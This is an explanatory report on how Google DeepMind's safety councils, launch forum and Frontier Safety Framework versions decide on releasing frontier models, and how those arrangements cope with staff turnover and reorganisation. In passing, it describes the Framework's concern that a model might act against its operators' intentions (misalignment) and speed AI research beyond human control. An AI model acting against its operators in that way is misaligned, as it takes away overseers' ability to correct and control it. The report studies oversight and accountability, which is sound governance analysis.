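# Committee-based safety oversight at Google DeepMind and how it withstands turnover

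## Google DeepMind, its safety framework and the question of who decides

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory based in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, Google's other large AI research group, in April 2023. The laboratory had about 6,000 employees in 2025. It develops Gemini, the family of models behind many of Google's products, as well as scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

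Before Google DeepMind releases one of its most capable models, internal committees and what the company calls "governance functions" must judge whether the model could help cause severe harm and whether its safeguards are good enough. No single publicly named safety officer is in charge. When committee members resign, change jobs or move with their team to another department, the effect on the review depends a good deal on how the company has divided the power to decide.

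### The laboratory, Google and Alphabet

The people who decide about a Gemini model may work in the laboratory or elsewhere in Google, or sit on the board of the parent company, Alphabet. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual filing with the US securities regulator, Alphabet describes itself as a collection of businesses, of which Google is the largest. Alphabet wholly owns Google, and Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both.

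Alphabet reports Google's results in two segments, Google Services and Google Cloud, but it books the central research that develops frontier models (the most capable models of their time) outside both, under "Alphabet-level activities". This shows where the costs appear in the accounts, but the chain of command can't be inferred from it.

Until August 2026, Hassabis was the laboratory's chief executive. Lila Ibrahim was chief operating officer, Helen King was vice president for responsibility, and Legg was chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that Google DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves model releases.

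Google reviews products built on a model separately from the model itself. It sends application launches through central expert risk reviews and other forums that deal only with applications. The laboratory may therefore approve a model before a different group at Google decides whether the model should operate a web browser on a user's behalf.

Alphabet's board has ten directors, seven of them independent under stock-exchange rules. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board accepts that it is ultimately responsible as a whole for overseeing risk, including the risks of AI. It delegates parts of this work to committees, including the Risk and Compliance Committee, which has existed only since October 2025 and covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The directors oversee risk in general terms, partly through management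 reports such as a yearly company-wide risk assessment, whereas the launch forum deals with particular models.

Some shareholders wanted the board to do more. *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a proposal on the website of the responsible-investment network PRI, criticizes Alphabet for leaving "an accountability gap" when it removed civil and human rights from two committee charters in October 2025. The board recommended voting against the AI oversight proposal at the June 2026 meeting, arguing that the full board already carries the responsibility and that the existing committees report to it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who are both directors, together held about 53% of the votes in April 2026, so no shareholder proposal could pass if both opposed it.

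### What the Framework is for

The Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework) is Google DeepMind's published protocol for severe risks from its most capable models. The laboratory's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions: 1.0 from May 2024, 2.0 from February 2025, 3.0 from September 2025 and 3.1 from 17 April 2026. Child safety, sexual content and medical information fall under other Google policies.

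Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four kinds of danger. A model might help someone build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, or be used to manipulate people on a large scale. The fourth domain, AI research itself, covers the risks that models could speed up AI development beyond society's ability to manage it and that a model might act against its operators' intentions, which researchers call misalignment.

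Staff set capability thresholds in advance by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need for each. Each threshold, called a critical capability level, is the level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. So far they exist only for weapons and for the combined domain of AI research and misalignment.

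### One model, from first test to release

Suppose the laboratory has trained a new model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Before the model's first release outside Google, staff carry out a critical capability assessment. Its central part is a set of early warning evaluations, which are tests that imitate particular threats. The testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing time that users will probably give it, because testing the model without them could miss abilities that appear only with such help.

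The results put the model past the alert threshold for cyber attacks. Google DeepMind sets this threshold a little below the critical capability level because it assesses models at intervals, and a fast-improving model could pass the critical level between two assessments. Once a model crosses the alert threshold, staff have to estimate how far it is from the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draw up a response plan. Most response plans consist mainly of safeguards. But if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

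Further training then makes the model stronger. Staff compare the new version with the last one they assessed in full, and repeat the assessment if the gain could undermine their earlier reasons for accepting the model. This time they find that it has reached the critical level for cyber. In version 3.1 of the framework, that means enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

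Security and deployment measures now apply. The security measures guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could remove the safeguards. For this level the laboratory recommends "Security Level 2+", a standard from the research organisation RAND with added defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The deployment measures restrict what users can get from the model. They include training it to refuse, monitoring its use, verifying users' identities and paying people who report weaknesses.

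Staff must then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all this. They may consider what competitors have already released, because releasing a model adds less danger if another company's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one month and unacceptable in another. Because the model has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, an argument open to assessment that they have reduced its severe risks to an acceptable level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the laboratory's plain-language account of these rules, promises a review of the safety case before every external launch at such a level. For advanced AI-research abilities, the promise also covers large-scale use inside the company.

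Under version 3.1, an external release may go ahead "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". The document's glossary does not define "governance function", the term for whoever makes that judgement. After the release, staff watch for incidents and send any material change in the safety case back to the appropriate governance function.

Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Someone has to judge whether a new version is different enough to test again, whether an alert threshold should move, and how much a competitor's careless release should count. The earliest judgement, whether the model has reached any of the levels, may matter most. If staff conclude that it has not, version 3.1 treats its risk as acceptable, and the Framework then requires neither a safety case nor a review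 of residual risk. The people who interpret the test results can therefore settle the matter without the Framework requiring any committee to look at it.

### Advising, approving and blocking

Companies often write that a committee "reviews" a model, but the word can refer to several different powers. The easiest way to tell which power a committee has is to ask what happens to a release if the committee disapproves or never meets.

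An advisory committee gives an opinion, which the people responsible for the model may follow or ignore. If the committee never meets, the release still goes ahead. Most of what Google DeepMind has published about its councils describes this advisory power. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates projects against Google's AI Principles, "advising and partnering with" the teams that do the work. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the AGI Safety Council, a separate group under Legg, as analysing risks and making recommendations on safety measures. Advice from senior people can carry great weight, and a team that ignored the chief operating officer would probably be criticised for it. But that weight comes from the adviser's rank, so it may be lost when the adviser leaves.

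When a model's release requires a committee's approval, the model stays inside the company if the committee never meets. Google says its Launch Review forum has the power to approve releases, and the rule on residual risk in version 3.1 of the safety framework also requires approval first. Google DeepMind does not state in that version whether the forum and the governance function consist of the same people.

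Blocking is the power to stop a release that others want, or to withdraw a model already in use. It overlaps with approval, because a committee can also stop a release by withholding its consent, provided that nobody can overrule it and there is no other route to release. Google DeepMind mentions "escalation procedures" in version 3.1 without describing them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a refusal is final or sends the question to a more senior executive.

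A model with dangerous cyber abilities can also be used inside Google without a finding of acceptable residual risk, because for misuse the rule applies only to external releases. For models that reach a level in the AI research and misalignment domain, the rule also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. A small release to trusted testers can go ahead without the critical capability assessment if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable.

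For models already on the market, version 3.1 provides for updating the risk assessment, the safety case and the safeguards. It contains no procedure for withdrawing a model. Google may well have one elsewhere, since any large software company needs a way to switch off a faulty product, but nothing in the Framework indicates who would use it.

### Turnover, continuity and accountability

Turnover happens when members or leaders leave, change roles or move to another part of the company. Continuity means that review goes on afterwards with the same standards, information and authority. New members who inherit the rules but not the test results have to start again. If they inherit both but lose the right to refuse, they can only advise.

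Accountability means being able to identify who made a decision, get their reasons and attach consequences to what they did. It concerns particular decisions, usually past ones. Continuity concerns how the next decision will go, and a committee can have either without the other.

Suppose six people approve the model with the cyber abilities, and four of them leave within a year. Their successors receive the written criteria, the old test results and the same power to refuse, and they treat the next model just as the old members would have, so the committee's standards survive the turnover. Then criminals use the first model to shut down a hospital's computers, and investigators want to know who accepted the risk. The minutes record only that the committee approved the model, and the two remaining members both remember having had doubts. Nobody can establish who was persuaded by what, so no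 one can reasonably be held responsible.

In a variation of this case with two details changed, the minutes record each member's vote and reasons, so investigators can find and question the four who left. But their successors never received the old test results, and a reorganization has reduced them to an advisory role. There is full accountability for the first decision, but the next model passes review after only a short conversation.

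The example suggests that spreading authority over several people and bodies could both keep review steady when leaders change and hide who decided. A group of six can lose a member without losing all its knowledge, but each member can also blame the other five for a decision.

Recent changes at Google DeepMind have made this question a practical one. In August 2026 Hassabis changed role and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, was to become senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Later that month, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would move from the laboratory to Google's global affairs organization.

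The current Framework, version 3.1, names no council, though version 2.0 named three. Its one short paragraph on governance says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but not who holds them. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, fairly calls the section "thin". Anyone who wants to know who decides has to piece it together from the laboratory's web pages, its reports on individual models, Google's progress report and Alphabet's filings. These were written at different times for different readers, and a body that appears in one may be missing from another.

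## The councils and forums that review Google DeepMind's models

Google, Google DeepMind and Alphabet have between them described five bodies that review the laboratory's models or advise on their risks. The Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council and the Launch Review forum belong to the laboratory. The Trust & Compliance Council and the AGI Futures Council are made up of people higher up in Google and Alphabet and deal mainly with broader questions than the release of a single model.

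### The Responsibility and Safety Council

In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed Lila Ibrahim and Helen King as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and listed no other members.

The fullest account of how the RSC works is three years old. In September 2023 the British government, preparing an international summit on AI safety, asked Google DeepMind how it kept its most advanced models safe. In its reply, Google DeepMind (2023) described the RSC as "a rotating set" of senior leaders, chosen to represent different teams and functions. The council had by then held regular review meetings for more than five years.

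Their main document is the Ethics and Safety Assessment. When a team wants to build a new model or update an old one, staff from the Responsible Development and Innovation group first work out with the developers whether the model could do harm. If it could, they write a standard assessment of its particular risks and benefits, how these might come about, and what the developers plan to do about the risks. They revise the assessment as the work goes on. Council members consider it alongside the model's test results, then recommend whether development or release should go ahead and on what conditions.

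The developers work on safeguards with colleagues elsewhere in the laboratory while the council holds its sessions. The council sometimes prompts a new safeguard, and the laboratory gives SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated content, as an example.

Google DeepMind has not published how long committee members serve, or whether they are replaced one at a time or all together. Rotation gives a committee practice in handing work over, and written assessments make handovers easier. But if most members leave at the same time, their successors may know a year-old case only from its file.

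The laboratory's descriptions of the council's power have varied a little. In the 2024 slide presentation *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*, Belias described the council as evaluating projects and advising teams, in almost the same words the company used on its page two years later. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that the council also implements technical and policy safeguards, which in 2023 had been the developers' job. This is weak evidence that the council had gained any new power, because it is a single sentence in an announcement about a research partnership, and the laboratory still described the council's role as advisory on its own page three months later.

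The council's standard has changed more clearly. Members judge projects against Google's AI Principles, which in 2023 still ruled out four kinds of application, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google rewrote the Principles in February 2025 and dropped that list. Even a council with no turnover would therefore have had to judge a proposed military project differently after the change.

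### The AGI Safety Council and the staff who prepare the papers

The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from AGI. These risks can come from misuse, misalignment or structural causes, meaning harm from interactions among many people and systems with no single one clearly at fault. According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a post Legg co-wrote, the council works closely with the RSC to evaluate AGI research and projects. Legg is the only member the post names.

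In spring 2024, Google DeepMind advertised for an "AGI Safety Manager" to run the council's operations and write the analyses and reports on which its members would base their decisions. The manager would be the first operational hire to support the council and would help define how it worked. Until then, the council seems to have had no staff member of its own to run it and no fully settled procedure. Any routine it had probably depended heavily on Legg and a few colleagues.

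The new manager was to join Responsible Development and Innovation, the same group that helps to write the RSC's assessments. A fairly small number of staff therefore prepared the papers for both councils. These staff have considerable influence, because the senior leaders on the councils have other full-time jobs and may first learn about a project from the briefing. If the briefing leaves out a risk, the leaders have to think of it themselves. If the group was part of the move of responsibility staff to global affairs that DIGITIMES reported, both councils will now depend on papers written outside the laboratory.

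Some evidence also comes from outside testers. Google (2025) told the OECD in a report that independent groups design their own tests of its frontier models. For Gemini 1.5, some groups tested full-time and others only one or two days a week. The groups periodically report their results to an internal team and to "governance groups", which Google does not identify at that point. The RSC may therefore read the testers' own words or only a staff summary.

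### Who approves a release

The Launch Review forum is the only one of the five bodies that Google has described as approving model releases. Version 2.0 of the Framework named the two laboratory councils and the Trust & Compliance Council as bodies that could approve a response plan. In its February 2026 progress report, Google does not identify the forum's chair or members, or explain what happens when they disagree.

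The same report does not mention the RSC or the AGI Safety Council. In March 2026, a month after the report came out, the laboratory's own page still presented the two councils as the main part of its internal governance and did not mention the forum. A reader would conclude from the report that the forum decides about models, but from the page that the RSC evaluates them and advises the teams.

Both accounts could be true. The RSC could advise early, while the developers can still change a model, and the forum could decide at the end whether to release it. The forum would then receive the RSC's recommendation along with other documents. This is probably roughly how it works, since the RSC was already making recommendations about release in 2023 and someone must have received them. But Google has not published any rule requiring the forum to read the recommendation or to explain a decision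 that departs from it.

The published wording also fits other arrangements. The same executives may sit on both bodies, which would make the distinction between advice and approval mostly a formality. Or the forum may have taken over the review of large models and left the council with research projects and collaborations. The effect of a departure depends on the arrangement. If Ibrahim and King also had votes in the forum, their leaving would affect the decision itself. If they only advised it, the forum could carry on without them, though it might be less well informed.

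In 2023 Google DeepMind was also considering an expert committee whose consent would have mattered more. Before training each frontier model, staff would assign it a risk category by comparing its expected performance with similar models, allowing some margin for error. During training they would check that the model was not much more capable than expected, and afterwards they would apply the safeguards for its category. A team that wanted weaker safeguards would have to take the model to the committee, which would study the test results and could change the category.

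The safeguards would have stayed in place if that committee had never met. By contrast, the RSC, as the laboratory described it that year, only made recommendations. The laboratory presented the plan as one approach it was exploring, seven months before publishing the first version of the Framework.

### The councils above the laboratory

Much more is public about the Trust & Compliance Council because of a lawsuit. In December 2021 two American public pension funds sued Alphabet's directors on the company's behalf, in a case that grew out of the antitrust proceedings against Google. Under the *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement*, filed in May 2025, Alphabet admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to maintain the council and to spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years.

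The settlement requires the council to include several senior vice presidents who report directly to the chief executive, and to meet at least once a quarter. The council discusses risks the company has rated high or critical, and recommends which to deal with first and what resources to spend on them. A steering committee of vice presidents meets at least six times a year and decides what to pass up to the council. The council helps the Risk and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board, which the board created under the same settlement.

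These duties last for at least four years after the court's final approval, so a new chief executive could not simply drop the council during that time. They cover general compliance and give the council no say over model releases. This report includes the council because version 2.0 of the Framework named it alongside the two laboratory councils. Alphabet may rename the council as long as its responsibilities continue, so if the name disappears from a later document, the committee may well still be meeting under another one.

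The board committee that the council assists is far easier to study. Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page lists three members, Roger Ferguson (chair), Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. The committee's public charter requires at least four meetings a year, with minutes. The board appoints the members and can remove them at any time. They can investigate whatever they think necessary, with full access to the company's records and employees, and can hire their own advisers. The charter does not mention AI. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about how a committee far from the models works, but very little about those that review the models every few weeks or months.

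The AGI Futures Council brings together members of Google's senior management and Alphabet's board. According to Google, it advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI. Its topics include spreading the benefits widely, technical safety, security and international standards. Some members sit on the board they advise, so their recommendations may carry more weight than ordinary advice. However, Google describes the council as an addition to the forums that review launches, so it probably doesn't help decide on particular Gemini models.

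| Body | Leader and other known members | What it receives | What it produces | Advises or approves | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King (March 2026); other senior leaders in rotation | Ethics and Safety Assessments; test results | Recommendations on whether to proceed, with conditions | Advises on releases; could approve response plans under version 2.0 of the Framework | Other members, quorum, voting rule, minutes, length of terms |
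| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg; no other known member | Staff analyses and reports on extreme risks from AGI | Recommendations on safety measures | Advises on safety measures; could approve response plans under version 2.0 of the Framework | Other members, quorum, voting rule, minutes, terms of office |
| Launch Review forum | Unknown | Proposed model launches; supporting papers unknown | Decisions on model releases | Approves | Chair, members, quorum, voting rule, minutes, terms of office |
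| Trust & Compliance Council | Several senior vice presidents who report to the chief executive; leader unknown | Recommendations and problems from its steering committee | Recommendations on priorities and resources | Advises on compliance; could approve response plans under version 2.0 of the Framework | Members' names, quorum, voting rule, minutes, terms of office |
| AGI Futures Council | Google senior managers and Alphabet directors; leader unknown | Unknown | Recommendations to the board and management on long-term questions | Advises | Members' names, quorum, voting rule, minutes, terms of office |

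Demis Hassabis is not among the known leaders. Neither of the laboratory's two councils lost a publicly named head as a direct result of his becoming chair of Google DeepMind in August 2026. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced the change. He may have had a seat in the Launch Review forum or final authority over its decisions.

### Earlier committees and what became of them

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology. Neither company disclosed the board's members, so outsiders could not tell what it reviewed or whether it was still meeting.

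DeepMind was much more open about its medical work. In 2016 it appointed a panel of outside reviewers for DeepMind Health, the division that built software for British hospitals, and the panel published yearly reports on its findings. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind its hospital app would join Google. The panel ended because the companies moved the work it was reviewing and did not keep the panel going at Google, not because its members had resigned or lost interest.

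Google's own council of outside experts lasted only nine days. Walker (2019), then the company's senior vice president for global affairs, announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. The council was meant to complement Google's internal reviews. Employees protested against the choice of one member, and on 4 April Google ended the council, explaining that it could not work as intended "in the current environment". The experts had no protection against this because the company that appointed them could also dismiss them all at once.

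It is unclear whether Google's Responsible AI Council still exists. In 2023 Google DeepMind described it as a group, including senior executives, that assessed new and high-risk problems in developing and releasing models. Google does not list it among the governance forums in its 2026 progress report. It may have dissolved the council, merged it into another body or left it out of the report.

One earlier committee seems to have continued under another name. In 2022 DeepMind called its internal review group the Institutional Review Committee. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023), based on an interview with Ibrahim, describes an internal review committee but doesn't name it. Its members included machine-learning researchers, engineers, ethicists, policy staff, and safety and security specialists. They met regularly to discuss how to extend a technology's benefits,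 whether to change an area of research, and which projects needed outside advice.

AlphaFold went through this kind of review. Before releasing the program's predictions of protein structures, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields from biosecurity to human rights. It had considered leaving out the low-confidence predictions, but kept them on the experts' advice. These turned out to be useful to biologists, because low confidence is often a sign that a protein has no fixed shape.

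In this case, outside advice led the laboratory to publish more than it had planned. This is good evidence that DeepMind would listen to experts about how to release something, but much weaker evidence about the committee's power to refuse a release, since the experts were not asking the laboratory to give up a launch or lose money. TNW also does not report what the internal committee recommended.

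Four months after that interview, DeepMind told the British government that the RSC had met regularly for five years. That period includes the time when DeepMind was using the name Institutional Review Committee. DeepMind is unlikely to have run two internal committees with such similar tasks at once, so the RSC is probably the older committee renamed. If so, DeepMind's main review group had lasted about eight years by 2026. Only its two co-chairs have been named, and almost everything else known about its members concerns their professions and rank.

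## What the framework says about who approves a model, and what the Gemini reports show

Google DeepMind's website still named the RSC and the AGI Safety Council in March 2026, six months after both names disappeared from the Framework. The councils had apparently continued, but the published rules, which had previously connected them with decisions about models in only two sentences, no longer did so at all.

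Google DeepMind published the Framework's four versions within 23 months. Version 3.1 seems to be the latest. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was still the newest version on the laboratory's list on 23 September 2026. A council member who joined when the first version came out and stayed for two years would have worked under all four.

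| Question | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the response plan? | Nobody named | Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Who judges the safety case? | Nobody named; safeguards had to meet a target in tests | An unnamed "corporate governance body" | An unnamed "governance function" | An unnamed "governance function", as part of its judgement on residual risk |
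| Who reviews adherence? | Nobody named | The AGI Safety Council, "periodically" | Unnamed staff assess it yearly; unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review the assessment | As in version 3.0 |
| Who approves changes to the Framework? | Nobody named | Nobody named | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review the new version; no approver given | As in version 3.0 |

### Version 1.0: a target to meet

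Version 1.0 has no section on governance. Google DeepMind wrote that "we will formulate a response plan" when a model passed its early warning evaluations, but did not specify who "we" were. The acknowledgements credit seven people, including Hassabis, Legg and King, with leading the work on the document, but do not identify who would apply its rules.

The first version included a release condition that the later ones lack. At one of its several levels of safeguards for released models, the laboratory would use a safety case to set a target in advance, such as a maximum number of incidents. It could release the model only after a red team, a group that attacks the safeguards as a hostile user would, had shown that they met the target. The laboratory called these levels illustrative, so this was more a sketch than a firm rule. But such a condition holds up well when people leave, because a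 new reviewer can compare a test result with a target on the first day. To judge whether a risk is "acceptable", the reviewer would first have to find out what the previous members accepted and why.

The laboratory also set a fairly precise testing schedule. It aimed to test its models each time their "effective compute" grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single measure that combines a model's size, training data, computing power and improvements in method. Later versions of the framework leave the timing to staff, who must decide whether a model has changed enough to need another assessment.

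If a model came close to a dangerous level before its safeguards were ready, the laboratory "would put on hold" further development or release, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Stopping work on a frontier model could cost a great deal of money, while more precise tests might take a few weeks. Version 1.0 does not indicate who would choose between them.

### Version 2.0: three councils, loosely joined

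Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) partly filled the gap. It provided that when a Google model reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as the two laboratory councils "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council, would review and approve the response plan.

The rule joined the three councils with "and/or", so approval could come from any one of them, any two, or all three. It introduced them with "such as", so bodies not on the list could also give approval. The rule therefore required approval without specifying which council had to give it.

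The framework's wording gave no single council the power to block a response plan, because approval from any one of the three was enough. If the AGI Safety Council had refused a plan for a model with strong cyber abilities, the developers could have taken the same plan to the RSC, or even to the Trust & Compliance Council, whose regular work is legal compliance across the company. Nothing suggests that this ever happened, and colleagues would probably have objected if someone had tried.

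There are sensible reasons to write a rule this way. A plan for a model that might help build weapons needs different experts from a plan for one that might deceive its operators, and a fixed list of councils can delay urgent work when one has lost its chair. A company could get the same flexibility by stating which council decides each kind of case and who takes over when that council cannot meet.

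Version 2.0 also left the timing open. It required the councils to approve the response plan, but did not require the release to wait for that approval. Version 1.0 had listed a pause as one of two things the laboratory "would" do, but in version 2.0 the plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" if the available safeguards are not good enough.

Version 2.0 doesn't specify who makes the more important decision, whether to release a model that has reached a critical capability level for misuse. It says only that "the appropriate corporate governance body" must find the safety case adequate before general release. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, describes the same step and doesn't identify the body either. The councils therefore lost a loosely worded role in approving response plans in September 2025,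 not a published right to approve releases.

The AGI Safety Council did receive a definite task, which was to "periodically review the implementation of the Framework". In all four versions, this is the only duty assigned to a single named body. The laboratory did not say how often the council would do the review or what would happen if it found a breach. Legg, who leads the council, had helped lead the work on version 1.0 and contributed to version 2.0, so he knew the rules unusually well but was reviewing the use of rules he had helped write.

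The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected the equivalent rules of several developers in November 2025. In its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), one company's entry describes a safety committee of the board that receives information on decisions and can reverse them. An outsider who knows that committee's members therefore knows who could have stopped a release. Version 2.0 of the framework named three councils but did not show who could stop a release.

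### Version 3.0: the names go, and the rule grows

Google DeepMind dropped the passage on the councils from version 3.0, which kept the response plans but no longer named anyone to approve them. The company replaced the AGI Safety Council's review with a yearly assessment of whether the Framework was still suitable and whether the company was following it. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" would review the results. The yearly schedule was an improvement on "periodically" because it set a deadline, but outsiders could no longer tell who was responsible for meeting it.

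The laboratory did not draw attention to the change. The announcement by Flynn and colleagues covers new risks and a more detailed assessment process but does not mention the councils, and the list of past versions at the end of the document gives only dates. Readers had to compare the two versions to notice the change. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute still quoted the passage on the three councils in its comparison. It accurately labelled the passage "Version 2.0", but a hurried reader could easily have taken it for the current rule.

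For safety cases, the "corporate governance body" of version 2.0 became a "governance function". A body is normally a group with members and meetings, but a function could be a committee, a department or one manager. The published wording would therefore allow Google to move the judgement from a council to a single executive without breaking its own rule.

Meanwhile, the framework began to require approval for more kinds of release, although outsiders knew less than before about who at Google gave it. In version 2.0, the safety case needed approval only before general availability, so a preview for selected customers probably fell outside the rule. Version 3.0 requires approval before any external deployment of a model that has reached a critical level for misuse. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires approval before large-scale use inside the company.

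Version 3.0 no longer mentions putting work on hold. The wider approval rule partly makes up for this, since a model at a critical level can't leave Google until the governance function agrees. But the rule doesn't cover training, so a team can keep making a dangerous model more capable without a finding that its deployment safeguards are adequate, although the rules on protecting the model's weights still apply.

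Version 3.0 also dropped some numbers. In version 1.0, a model reached one critical level for AI research if it could significantly speed up work at a leading laboratory, for example through a threefold gain in algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, the example was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress. In version 3.0, progress must be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure. A model reached one of the cyber levels in version 2.0 if it cut the cost of serious attacks by a factor of ten or more. Since version 3.0, the test has been whether it adds expected harm "at severe scale".

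Flynn and colleagues present this as a sharpening, because the new definitions concentrate on harm and identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. They have a point, since a tenfold saving on an attack does no damage if nobody would carry it out. But when the definition contains no figure, more depends on the people who interpret it, and those people may change from one model to the next. The Future of Life Institute's later report card, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), found that the frameworks of five leading companies, including Google DeepMind, sometimes lack both quantitative thresholds and "clear decision authority". A company can manage without one of these if the other is strong, because it helps to know who decides when a threshold is vague, and a precise threshold lets outsiders check the result even if they don't know who decided.

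Google DeepMind has not explained why it removed the names. It may have handed approval of response plans to another group, such as the Launch Review forum. Lawyers may have advised against naming committees in a document that regulators were beginning to read. Or the editors may have wanted to stop having to update a list of councils. All three explanations fit the published text, but they have very different implications for who decides.

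### Version 3.1: a governance section without a decision-maker

In version 3.1 of the framework, Google DeepMind brought back the heading "Governance and Accountability" from version 2.0. In the three sentences under it, the company calls its internal structure "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with a way to escalate problems. In the list of changes at the end of the document, the company calls this section a description of its internal governance structure.

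The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes that the framework does not specify who takes which decision, how escalation works, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. Rijo counts the paragraph among the new version's editorial changes, which seems right. A company could publish the same three sentences whether its safety council had a veto or had not met for a year.

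The more important changes are elsewhere in the document. A model that reaches only a tracked capability level now also needs the governance function's approval before an external release. The conditions for accepting a model's risk also became firmer. Version 3.0 counted a model's risk as acceptable "if, for example," certain conditions held, and version 3.1 removed the words "for example," which had left room for other routes.

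Other changes give the staff and the governance function more discretion. Under version 3.0, a new version of a model needed another risk assessment if it had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 requires a full assessment only if staff also believe that the improvement could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the model.

The waiver of the full assessment for small releases to trusted testers is also new. Version 3.0 required a risk assessment before the first external deployment of every new frontier model, with no such exception. The governance function can grant the waiver only if it finds that the small scale of the release, together with the safeguards, would keep the remaining risk acceptable even if the model had reached a tracked or critical level.

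This is reasonable, because outside experts often need access to a model in order to test it, and requiring a complete assessment first would shut out some of the people who could improve it. The weakness is that whoever holds the function has to make this judgement before seeing the full results. The glossary defines a low-risk external deployment as a small private release to particular groups or organisations, but it sets no maximum number of users. Whoever holds the function therefore has to decide whether a release that grows from fifty testers to five hundred still counts as small. An experienced committee might have settled this in an earlier case, but a new one would need to find the record of that case, if there is one.

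Response plans have also become easier to satisfy on paper, since a plan may now include moving the alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level. Under version 2.0, a governance body would have had to approve such a plan. Version 3.1 no longer requires a second opinion, so the people who set the threshold could respond to an alert by changing the threshold themselves. They may have excellent technical reasons to do so, because a threshold that every new model crosses is useless, but a second opinion would still be valuable.

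Finally, version 3.0 promised that the company would "update" the Framework at least once a year, while version 3.1 promises only to "review" it. Outsiders can check for an update from the date of the newest version, but a review may end with no change and leave no public trace.

### What follows from leaving out the name

Version 3.1 of the framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function", so Google could change who has the power to accept residual risk without changing the text or departing from it. If Google took this power from a council of safety researchers and gave it to three executives responsible for product launches, the executives would become the appropriate governance function. If a published rule had reserved the power for the council by name, Google would have had to change the rule or openly depart from it, and journalists or shareholders could have asked why.

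Google has already moved staff without having to change the Framework. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, relays Quartz's account of the responsibility team's move to global affairs, which Google planned to complete in early September 2026. The team tests Gemini models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so its work feeds directly into the assessments that the Framework requires. When Rijo looked at the list of editions later that month, version 3.1 was still the newest.

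Leaving the approving body unnamed helps continuity. After a reorganization, staff can apply the rules without waiting for a new edition, and no release goes ahead under a committee that no longer exists. The duty to obtain approval also survives the departure of any particular person. If Google had named a council and then dissolved it, someone might have argued that the duty had ended too.

The wording would be just as stable if the review process had stopped working. An outsider can confirm that the rule is still there, but can't tell whether the people applying it have the same powers, information or independence as their predecessors. The GovAI review points out that version 3.1 refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind". Almost any part of a very large company could therefore be responsible for the review, including the division that wants to sell the model.

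People inside the company have access to more information. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the Framework both refer to a record of adherence to it, which staff can use in the yearly assessment. If that record includes who approved each model and on what evidence, a new committee member could learn a lot from it quickly. Google DeepMind has not described what the record contains, and the Framework does not require the company to publish the yearly assessment.

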